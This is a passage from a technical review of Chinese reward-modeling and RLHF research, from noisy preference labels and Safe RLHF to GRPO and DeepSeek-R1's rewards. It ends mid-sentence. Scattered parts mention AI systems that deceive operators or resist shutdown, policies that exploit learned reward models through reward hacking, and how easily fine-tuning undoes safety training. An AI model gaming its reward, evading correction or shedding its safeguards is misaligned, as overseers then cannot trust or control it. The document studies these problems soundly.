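loss = −(1 − α) log σ(d) − α log σ(−d)

With α at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer a 90% chance of being preferred, which means a gap of about 2.2 between the two answers' scores. The ordinary loss always falls as the gap grows, so it trains the model to be more certain even when the label is wrong. The group also tried an adaptive margin, which requires a wider gap for pairs with a stronger preference.

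The ordinary reward model did better than the repaired ones on the original validation labels. But those labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training data, and on labels from GPT-4 the repaired models were more stable and did better overall. The repairs had a clearer effect on PPO, which the group ran without the KL penalty that Part I had found so important. With the ordinary reward model, the language model's drift became fast and erratic late in training, while with the repaired ones it grew steadily. Some of PPO's instability therefore seems to come from bad labels. GPT-4 also judged the resulting models much less harmful, but the gains in helpfulness were smaller.

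Using reward models to correct human preference labels is risky. Ten models trained on the same data share its biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and will all give confident scores that reflect them. A negative average can also reflect an unusual but sincere preference rather than a mistake. The method cannot distinguish the two, and flipping a sincere label would replace a minority view with the majority's.

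Part II also introduces MetaRM, which addresses a problem that clean labels don't solve. As PPO changes the language model, its answers look less like those the reward model learned from, and their scores bunch together. MetaRM first adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for the new answers. It then measures the ordinary loss on the old preference pairs and uses the result to update the original reward model. People preferred the resulting language model to its starting point 48% of the time after one round of training on harmlessness, 72% after three and 68% after four. The gains may have stopped because spreading the scores separates the new answers without showing which are better. That information still comes only from the old labels.

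### UltraFeedback

In RRHF, Yuan and colleagues had already used a cheaper source of new labels, ChatGPT's scores, to train a small chatbot called Wombat. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used AI scoring on a much larger scale, with GPT-4 as the judge. The project was based at Tsinghua, with partners at the University of Illinois and at companies including Tencent.

UltraFeedback uses 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. It includes the full training sets of two datasets whose questions can lead a model to repeat a myth or accept a false premise. It also samples 10,000 prompts from each of two collections of machine-written instructions and conversations, and 20,000 from chats that ChatGPT users had shared. The rest come from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks.

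For each prompt, four models picked at random from a pool of 17 wrote an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to weak open models and included several sizes of the same model, because if all the good answers came from one family, a reward model could learn to recognize that family's style instead of quality. Each model also received a random instruction, such as to admit uncertainty, which made the answers more varied.

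GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given all four answers together, with a written description of what each score meant, and had to explain each score it gave. When asked about the best time to take vitamin D, for example, the open model Falcon gave a short, general reply and got 3 for following instructions. GPT-4's own answer got 4 because it could have been more detailed, and two longer answers from Llama 2 and a Tsinghua model each got 5. Separately, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer. The dataset contained about 256,000 scored answers, which yielded 340,025 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as Anthropic's helpfulness data.

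To train a reward model called UltraRM, Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores for each answer and used the ordinary pairwise loss with a margin m, which is larger when GPT-4's scores are further apart:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

UltraRM's training data also included about 410,000 human preference pairs from three other datasets. The model predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time, averaged over four test sets. A version trained only on GPT-4's scores reached 66.8%, and the reward model from Fudan's Part I reached 58.3%. UltraRM's lead over Fudan's model can't be attributed to the data alone, because UltraRM has 13 billion parameters and Fudan's model has 7 billion. The 66.8% result is more telling, because it shows that a model trained without human labels could predict human choices fairly well.

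The group also used UltraRM to improve a Tsinghua chatbot. Using UltraRM to pick the best of 16 answers raised the chatbot's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 77% to 92%. Training the chatbot using PPO with UltraRM raised its average win rate on three benchmarks from 53% to 70%. GPT-4 judged all of these comparisons.

### Labels from an American model

One objection is that models trained this way learn GPT-4's preferences, including its mistakes and whatever values OpenAI trained into it. Using GPT-4 to evaluate them as well could hide the problem, because GPT-4 would supply both the training feedback and the scores.

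Cui and colleagues tested this by asking three students to judge 400 pairs of answers. Counting ties, GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The students agreed with each other only 55% to 58% of the time. On this evidence, GPT-4 matches a person's judgments about as well as another person does. Fudan's Part II reported that GPT-4 agreed with its annotators much more often, 91% of the time, perhaps because the answers in its comparisons differed more.

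But average agreement can hide consistent errors. On the 266 pairs for which the students had a majority view, GPT-4 gave the Tsinghua models an average win rate of 67.3% and the students gave them 64.3%. These averages were close because larger differences on individual benchmarks largely canceled out. GPT-4's figure was 15 points higher than the students' on one benchmark and 11 points lower on another. For reasoning questions, an expert worked out the correct answers, and the results were closer to the students' judgments than to GPT-4's.

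The paper acknowledges that AI judges can favor longer answers, certain styles and certain positions in a list, but it barely addresses values. The group deliberately left safety conversations out of the dataset, so agreement on its questions does little to show whether Chinese users would share GPT-4's judgment on a sensitive subject. Groups concerned about values could still pay for human labels, as Fudan did for its Chinese pairs and Peking University did for BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

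### ImageReward

Tsinghua and the company Zhipu AI extended reward modeling to images, also using human labels. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators ranked four to nine images for each prompt, using prompts that real users had written for image generators. Two months of work produced 136,892 comparison pairs from 8,878 prompts. The loss is the same as for text, with an image in place of the answer.

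ImageReward matched human preferences between images 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the best earlier scoring method. That may be close to the highest accuracy possible, because two annotators agreed only about 65% of the time.

PPO requires the probability of the model's output, which most image generators can't provide. They start from random noise and remove it in steps. Xu and colleagues used 40 steps and noticed that after about 30, the reward model's scores already distinguished good images from bad ones. Their training method, ReFL, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image and scores it, then adjusts the generator directly to raise the score. People preferred the trained generator's images to the original's 59% of the time.

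### What became of these methods

PPO was still widely used in 2025. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the predominant method for RLHF and PPO-max as a more stable variant, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses PPO as the industry standard. An April 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, treats PPO more as the method of the early large systems. PPO remains an important baseline but takes a lot of compute, partly because of its value model. GRPO replaces that model by comparing several answers to the same prompt. RRHF had also compared answers this way, but without reinforcement learning.

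PickScore, a similar model, soon followed ImageReward. Its developers collected preferences through a public web application. *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) lists the two models together. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) cites Part II's work on noisy labels.

UltraFeedback stayed in use longer than GPT-4, the model that labeled it. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), for example, used it to study mixing old and newly generated preference data. Researchers could also reuse the prompts without GPT-4's judgments. *Text2Grad* (2025) replaced those judgments with new annotations that quote the exact phrases that make an answer good or bad, which a score from 1 to 5 can't show.

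## Peking University's work on safety constraints, 2023 to 2025

Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University focused mainly on safety conversations, which Tsinghua researchers left out of their UltraFeedback dataset. The group collected human judgments of harmful answers, used them to limit harm during training, and built a small model that corrects the answers of larger ones. It then studied why safety training is so easy to undo.

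### BeaverTails

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two can conflict. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, a detailed recipe is the most helpful answer and also the most harmful. Annotators who have to pick one "better" answer must decide for themselves how much harm matters, and they will decide differently. Anthropic had also collected separate comparisons for the two goals, but on different conversations, while BeaverTails has both judgments for the same answers.

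Most of the questions came from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke bad behavior. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot based on LLaMA, wrote several answers to each. Annotators first checked every question and answer against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
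- privacy violations
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- unethical behavior without violence
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organized crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

Annotators labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They judged the question and answer together because a good answer can make a harmful question harmless. For example, "You can't, it's illegal" is a safe reply to someone who asks how to steal from a grocery store. The annotators then ranked the answers, and in the harmlessness ranking every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one.

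The larger of the two released versions has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 different question-answer pairs, each labeled by about three people. It also has 361,903 preference pairs for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% on which answer was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful.

### The cost model

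Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned the two kinds of label into two scoring models. The reward model learns from the helpfulness pairs with the ordinary pairwise loss. The cost model c learns from the harmlessness pairs, and a higher cost means a more harmful answer. Its loss has extra terms for the safety labels:

loss = −log σ( c(more harmful) − c(less harmful) ) − log σ( s₁ · c(more harmful) ) − log σ( s₂ · c(less harmful) )

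The signs s₁ and s₂ are +1 if annotators labeled the corresponding answer unsafe and −1 if they labeled it safe. The pairwise part alone would leave the zero point arbitrary, as in an ordinary reward model. The sign terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

If an unsafe answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1, the loss is 0.49. If both costs rise by 3, to 5 and 2, the gap stays the same, but the loss rises to 2.18 because the safe answer now has a positive cost. This fixes the zero point of the cost scale, which makes it possible to set a limit on cost.

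### The constraint and its multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer the model could give to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average:

maximize: average r(x, y), subject to: average c(x, y) ≤ limit

The usual KL penalty still applies. To solve the problem, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like a price on harm:

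maximize: average r(x, y) − λ · ( average c(x, y) − limit ), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose the limit is zero and the model can give either of two answers. Answer A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while answer B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. A's total is 3 − 2λ and B's is 2 + λ.

| λ | Total for A | Total for B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 | Tie |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | B |

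Training adjusts the price as it goes along:

log λ(new) = log λ(old) + α · λ(old) · ( average cost − limit )

λ rises while the average cost is above the limit, which gives harm more weight, and falls once the cost is below the limit, so training can again focus on helpfulness. In the first round of training, λ started at 1, the step size α was 0.01 and the limit was zero. An average cost of 2 would raise λ to 1.02, and one of −1 would lower it to 0.99.

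A simpler alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even moderate weights (1 and 2) did worse than the moving multiplier in evaluations by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should lead to the same model, so the multiplier's main advantage may be that nobody has to find that value by trial and error.

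### Three rounds of Beaver

The group began with its own reproduction of Alpaca-7B and trained it in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the current model answered a set of prompts, annotators labeled the answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before running the constrained reinforcement learning. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model themselves and added the successful prompts to the set.

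On the group's test prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

These are large improvements, but the test closely resembled the training. The researchers wrote many of the test prompts for the same 14 harm categories and took others from their own attacks, and their own annotators judged the answers. The experiments covered only single questions, not long conversations in which a user repeatedly presses the model.

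Labeling helpfulness and safety separately seems to have helped. When Dai and colleagues had annotators give one overall preference, agreement between them was 61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. In the BeaverTails experiments, a model trained with ordinary PPO on overall preferences beat Alpaca 65% of the time on helpfulness and 69% on harmlessness, while a model trained with Safe RLHF beat it 86% and 83% of the time. The two models differed in both labels and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

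### What an average allows

A limit on average cost allows some harmful answers as long as enough others are very safe. In the second and third rounds, the limit was −3. If 95 of 100 answers have a cost of −4 and the other five are harmful, with a cost of 10, the average is −3.3, which meets the limit.

The cost is also a poor measure of severity. The cost model learned from labels that marked which answers were worse and which were unsafe, but not how much worse they were. It could therefore give instructions for a bomb only a slightly higher cost than a crude insult. A rare answer that could get someone killed might then barely change the average cost.

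Several later methods change the constraint or how training enforces it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them: HC-RLHF (2025), which replaces the plain average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs and so deals more directly with rare, severe harms. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the changing multiplier, and *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds the constraint to DPO. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that handle images. All of these methods still depend on someone's labels of what is harmful.

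### Who defined harm

For BeaverTails, a Chinese data-labeling company supplied about 70 annotators from a pool of roughly 200, choosing those who matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. In the first two weeks, the researchers rejected every batch of labels. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to about 90%, partly because the researchers split the safety question into 14 yes-or-no questions. The annotators had partly learned to apply the researchers' definition of harm, so this agreement doesn't show that people in general would judge the same way. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the preferences in the data.

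Under the labeling guide, annotators were to treat strong subjective opinions on politics as unsafe and balanced answers as safe. The guide's examples of sensitive political subjects included both the US president and the Chinese government. Its violence and incitement category included encouraging users to take part in demonstrations, so an answer that urged someone to join a peaceful protest could count as unsafe. Many developers elsewhere would reject that rule, but they could use the same algorithm with different labels.

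Such choices carry over when other groups reuse the data. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) relabeled 10,000 examples from BeaverTails with the Peking University group's released reward and cost models, and treated those models as the ground truth for some of its experiments. The Peking University group also released the data from its three Safe RLHF rounds, which later papers use under the name PKU-SafeRLHF.

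### Aligner

Safe RLHF adds a cost model to PPO's four networks, and developers have to repeat the training for each new language model. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, left the language model alone and trained a smaller one to edit its answers. The editor, called Aligner, learns from triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer:

loss = −log μ( corrected answer | original answer, question )

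Here μ is Aligner's probability for the corrected answer. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. GPT-4, Llama 2 and human annotators wrote the corrections and left answers that were already good unchanged. Aligner is trained first to copy answers and then to correct them, so it is less likely to make unnecessary changes. It doesn't need access to the parameters of the model whose answers it corrects, so it can edit the output of a commercial model such as GPT-4.

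The group tested Aligner on 11 models. The table gives the percentage improvement over the original answers for the version with 7 billion parameters.

| Quality and test | Average of 11 models | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: empathetic dialogue | 82.5 | 27.7 | 95.0 |
| Helpfulness: reasoning about conversations | 55.2 | 6.2 | 70.1 |
| Helpfulness: BeaverTails | 27.6 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
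| Helpfulness: HarmfulQA | 16.1 | 16.3 | −6.6 |
| Harmlessness: BeaverTails | 21.2 | 25.8 | 2.4 |
| Harmlessness: HarmfulQA | 26.4 | 28.0 | 4.1 |
| Honesty: TruthfulQA | 4.0 | −1.2 | 9.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a 68.9% improvement in helpfulness, which is the average of the top two rows. On the two sets of harmful questions, helpfulness improved by an average of 21.9%. Aligner also did little to improve the safety of the Llama 2 model, which had already gone through extensive safety training.

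Asking a model to criticize and revise its own answer is an alternative that needs no training. For GPT-4, self-criticism improved helpfulness by 27% and harmlessness by 15%, while Aligner improved them by 17% and 27%. Aligner does need training, but Ji and colleagues estimate that for a model with 70 billion parameters, DPO takes 11 times as many training resources as Aligner, and RLHF takes 22 times as many. However, Aligner has to process every answer for as long as the system is in use, so a popular service could use up the resources saved in training.

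Developers can avoid this by using Aligner only to make training data. They train the main model on pairs in which Aligner's correction is the preferred answer and the original is the rejected one. Three rounds of this training improved both the safety and helpfulness of an Alpaca model, while ordinary RLHF and DPO improved helpfulness but left the answers unsafe. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time, which can fix a mistake before the main model builds on it.

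### The alignment survey

Most of the group's experiments were about how chatbots answer harmful questions. Its survey, *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), covers a much wider field, including systems that deceive their operators or resist shutdown. The survey has 24 authors, most of them at Peking University and the others at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Southern California. They have revised it several times, including in February 2024.

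The survey gives four objectives for an aligned system, abbreviated as RICE:

- Robustness: it behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and when someone is trying to make it fail.
- Interpretability: people can understand its reasoning, and it doesn't hide that reasoning.
- Controllability: people can direct it, correct it and shut it down.
- Ethicality: it respects human norms and values.

Ji and colleagues treat these as intermediate goals that help a system follow human intentions. A system can also meet one goal without meeting another. For instance, a model might refuse every harmful request in ordinary use but comply with a cleverly worded one.

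They divide work toward these goals into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment is training. It includes learning from feedback, such as RLHF, and learning under distribution shift, which means keeping a system aligned in situations unlike those in training. Their example is an agent that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end anyway.

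Backward alignment means checking a trained system and governing its use. Checking includes safety tests, deliberate attacks and attempts to understand a network's internal workings. Governance includes regulation, companies' own rules and outside audits. The findings set the requirements for the next round of training, so training and backward alignment form a cycle. Beaver's researchers followed a small version of this cycle by attacking each model and training the next one on the attacks that succeeded.

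Many alignment researchers instead distinguish outer alignment, whether the stated goal matches what the designers want, from inner alignment, whether the trained system pursues the stated goal. The survey's two parts of forward alignment roughly correspond to these. Ji and colleagues prefer their own terms because people use "inner" and "outer" inconsistently, and because the older division leaves out testing and governance. Their scheme is easier to match to research projects but less useful for explaining a particular failure, since the same bad behavior can come from poor feedback or from an unfamiliar situation.

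The survey *AI Alignment* drew on Western discussions of extreme risk from the start. Its references include forum posts as well as papers, according to its announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. The announcement also included a request for corrections from readers. In an earlier abstract, Ji and colleagues quoted the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The abstract of the 2024 revision omits the quotation, but the main text keeps it. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) also cite the statement in the abstract of their Chinese-language overview, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, so they raised the subject with Chinese readers too.

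### Why safety training wears off

By 2024, several groups had shown that a little further fine-tuning could make an aligned model unsafe again, sometimes even when the new data was harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which won a best paper award at ACL in 2025. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that an aligned model tends to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

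They treat a language model as a compression program. A token takes one bit to store if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and four bits if the probability is 1/16, so better prediction makes the file smaller. When a model of limited size compresses several datasets together, it gets the smallest total by concentrating on the largest one, which is the pretraining data.

Now add a small third dataset, which stands for later fine-tuning. Compression gets worse for both the pretraining data and the alignment data, but at very different rates:

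rate of loss on alignment data ≈ constant × k × rate of loss on pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data, the effect of alignment should fade on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

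The proof makes the strong assumption that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common texts and many rare ones, and that this distribution has the same shape in every dataset. This is the paper's main stated theoretical limitation. The proof also assumes that the model learns all the data together, whereas real models are trained on the alignment data after pretraining and on the new data last. Order could matter a lot, since the most recent training often has the strongest effect. The theorem is better read as a reason to expect elasticity than as a way to predict how fast a particular model will lose its safety training.

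One experiment tested whether it is easier to return a model to an earlier stage of training than to move it to a later one. The researchers fine-tuned a model in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Going backward gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were large (0.159 against 0.202) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The result fits the theory, but the later copies had also had more training, which could lower their loss for unrelated reasons.

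In another experiment, Ji and colleagues tested what they call rebound. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, either positive movie reviews or safe answers from BeaverTails, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. They used the cost model from Safe RLHF to score the safety of the answers. Models that had seen more good examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model getting close to its pretrained behavior.

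The researchers compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that rebound was stronger in the larger models. A 72-billion-parameter version also showed rebound. In TinyLlama, a small open model, rebound grew with the amount of pretraining across copies saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If these patterns hold generally, safety training will become easier to undo as models improve.

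Part of this has a simpler explanation. Larger and better-trained models learn faster from any examples, including bad ones, so their scores would drop quickly even without a pull toward pretraining. The scores measure sentiment and safety, and don't directly show how close a model has come to its original state. But fast learning alone doesn't explain why models with more good training ended up worse than those with less. The researchers also found the same pattern when they reversed the order on the movie reviews, training on negative examples before positive ones, and that result can't be explained by bad behavior being easier to learn.

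Elasticity matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download. A harmful-answer rate like Beaver's 2.45% is measured before someone else trains the model further, and training on a few hundred examples may be enough to change that rate. Ji and colleagues suggest removing harmful text before pretraining, so that a model has less bad behavior to return to, but concede that this would be expensive.

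## Rewards for reasoning, 2023 to 2026

A program can check a model's math by comparing the final answer with the known one, and its code by running tests, whereas deciding whether an answer is harmful takes human judgment. From late 2023, Chinese groups used such automatic checks to train models to reason. At first they trained reward models on checked answers, and later they used the result of the check as the reward.

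### Math-Shepherd

An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score and is trained on solutions with right and wrong final answers. A process reward model scores each step, so it can also show where a solution went wrong. In 2023, OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human-labeled steps from math solutions. Few groups could afford to build a similar dataset, since the annotators had to be able to follow the math.

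Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. Most of the researchers worked at Peking University or DeepSeek. They counted a step as good if a model could still reach the right answer from it. To label a step, they had a language model continue from that point and finish the solution eight times. If six of the eight completions reach the known answer, the step can get either of two labels:

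soft label = 6 / 8 = 0.75

hard label = 1, because at least one completion succeeded

A step with one success in eight gets a soft label of 0.125 but a hard label of 1, because only a step with no successes gets a hard label of 0. The group trained on hard labels because they fit ordinary language-model training code, and found little difference between the two kinds of label in tests.

The resulting model scores a solution by its worst step. The researchers first used it to choose among 256 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote for each problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it chose a correct solution 44.5% of the time. Taking the most common answer gave 39.4%, and an outcome reward model gave 40.4%. On GSM8K, a set of easier grade-school problems, the figures were 93.2%, 88.0% and 91.8%, in the same order.

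They also used it as the reward for PPO, with a reward after every step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with the outcome reward model, which doesn't use step rewards, reached 81.8% and 31.3%, a little over 60% of the gain on each benchmark.

Step scores can flag errors that an outcome score misses, as in one problem from a Hungarian school exam. A sequence starts at 18 and changes by d each time, so its first six terms add up to 108 + 15d. One solution gave the sum as 90 + 15d and ended with the wrong answer, but the outcome reward model scored it above a correct solution (0.84 against 0.73). Math-Shepherd gave the mistaken step only 0.53 and two later steps 0.38.

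Math-Shepherd also chose answers on MATH better than a model trained on PRM800K. But its dataset was four times as large, and PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test, so the result doesn't show that sampled labels are better than human ones. When the researchers labeled 160 steps by hand, hard labels based on four completions were right 86% of the time. With more completions the hard labels got worse, because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer from a bad step.

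### GRPO

PPO's value model is usually about as large as the language model and is hard to train, because it must make an estimate at every token while the reward arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed the value model. Some of the team had also worked on Math-Shepherd, and the lead authors included interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities.

Their algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

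advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

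| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on training, as does a rare failure on an easy one. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens with problems that are much too hard or much too easy.

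GRPO otherwise resembles PPO, with clipped probability ratios and a KL penalty. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake in a solution that still reaches the right answer is rewarded as much as the correct steps.

DeepSeekMath's rewards came from a reward model trained on data built with Math-Shepherd's method, not directly from checking answers. With about 144,000 questions and 64 answers per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. Accuracy also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test whose questions were not in the reinforcement learning data. In a smaller experiment, rewarding each step worked better than rewarding only the whole answer.

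### What sampled step labels measure

In early 2025, step rewards still seemed worth having if someone could make them cheaply. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team followed the Math-Shepherd method with more data and were disappointed by the results. They compared models trained on labels from different sources.

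| Source of step labels | Solutions | Finding errors (score out of 100) | Choosing the best of 8 answers (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Sampling, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The error-finding test, ProcessBench, measures whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The model trained on human labels did best, with the smallest dataset. On the other test, the model trained on Qwen's sampled labels scored highest of the four, but none did as well as choosing the most common answer (66.2%).

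Zhang and colleagues explain that sampling estimates how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, as a value model does, rather than whether the step is correct. A strong model can make an arithmetic slip, correct it later and still get the right answer, so the slip gets a good label, while a weak model can fail after a sound step, which can then get a bad label.

Choosing the best of eight answers only checks final answers, so it can't reveal this problem. The Qwen team therefore looked at solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Several published process reward models had also mostly turned into outcome reward models. More than 40% of the time, they gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer.

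To fix this, the team kept a solution only if sampling and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. With more data, the final 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and chose correct answers 67.6% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that the team prompted to look for mistakes, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench.

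Human labels have errors too. Shao and colleagues estimated that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. But the human annotators were at least trying to judge whether each step was correct.

### Step rewards from final answers alone

Another way to avoid step labels uses the algebra behind DPO, which expresses a reward as a ratio of two models' probabilities. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applied it to reasoning. Here φ is a language model trained as the reward model, and π₀ is a frozen reference model:

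score of an answer = β log[ φ(answer) / π₀(answer) ]

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each step:

reward for a step = β log[ φ(step | earlier steps) / π₀(step | earlier steps) ]

Training requires only a correct-or-incorrect label for each final answer. In the version with the simplest loss, σ(score) is the predicted probability that the answer is correct, and training pushes it toward 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones.

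Suppose β is 1 and a solution has three steps. φ assigns each of the first two steps twice the probability that π₀ does, and the third step one-eighth the probability. The step rewards are 0.69, 0.69 and −2.08, which add up to −0.69. This total corresponds to a one-in-three chance that the solution is right. Only the third step has a negative reward, and the model identifies it without having been trained on step labels. In experiments with 33,000 math problems and eight solutions to each, adding step labels to the training brought no further improvement.

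PRIME uses this reward model in reinforcement learning. Tsinghua's Ganqu Cui, the first author of UltraFeedback, and 22 co-authors introduced the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025). A program checks the language model's new answers, and PRIME uses the results to update the reward model as well as the language model. It then combines the step rewards with the checked outcome, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. The updates let the reward model adapt as the language model changes, which was also the aim of Fudan's MetaRM.

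PRIME raised average scores on several reasoning tests by 15.1% over the fine-tuned model it started from. The resulting model, trained on a tenth as much data, also beat Qwen's math model of the same size on seven tests. But step rewards can be useful without being accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested two process reward models built with the implicit method. Both scored about 31 on ProcessBench and were worse than majority voting at choosing answers.

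The method also needs tasks with a clear right or wrong outcome. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out this limit and instead compares pairs of attempts at the same task using a loss similar to DPO's.

### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which DeepSeek posted in January 2025 and *Nature* published that September, did without trained reward models for reasoning. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained one, with no supervised fine-tuning. It used GRPO with 16 answers to each question and this reward:

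reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy reward comes from checking final answers and running code, and the format reward comes from checking that the model put its reasoning between the required markers.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became much longer, and it went back to check its own work more often. But it mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and was weak at tasks such as writing.

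DeepSeek avoids neural reward models here, whether they score outcomes or steps, for two reasons. In its experience, the model being trained ends up exploiting them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the rest of the process. The January version of the paper also described a failed attempt to use process reward models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses this attempt as a case study. Outside well-defined math problems, it is hard to define a step and harder to tell whether one is correct. According to DeepSeek, using a trained model to judge steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

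"Inevitably" is strong, given that PRIME had just reported good results with step rewards. But PRIME trained a 7-billion-parameter model, about a hundredth the size of R1, and a flaw in a reward model matters more the longer and harder a system trains against it. The way algorithms use step rewards can also make hacking worse. They usually credit a step with the sum of all the rewards that follow, so a few falsely high scores can give a bad solution a high total reward. PURE, another method in the post-training survey, uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum.

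R1 itself had to do more than math, so DeepSeek went back to reward models for general requests. It used two:

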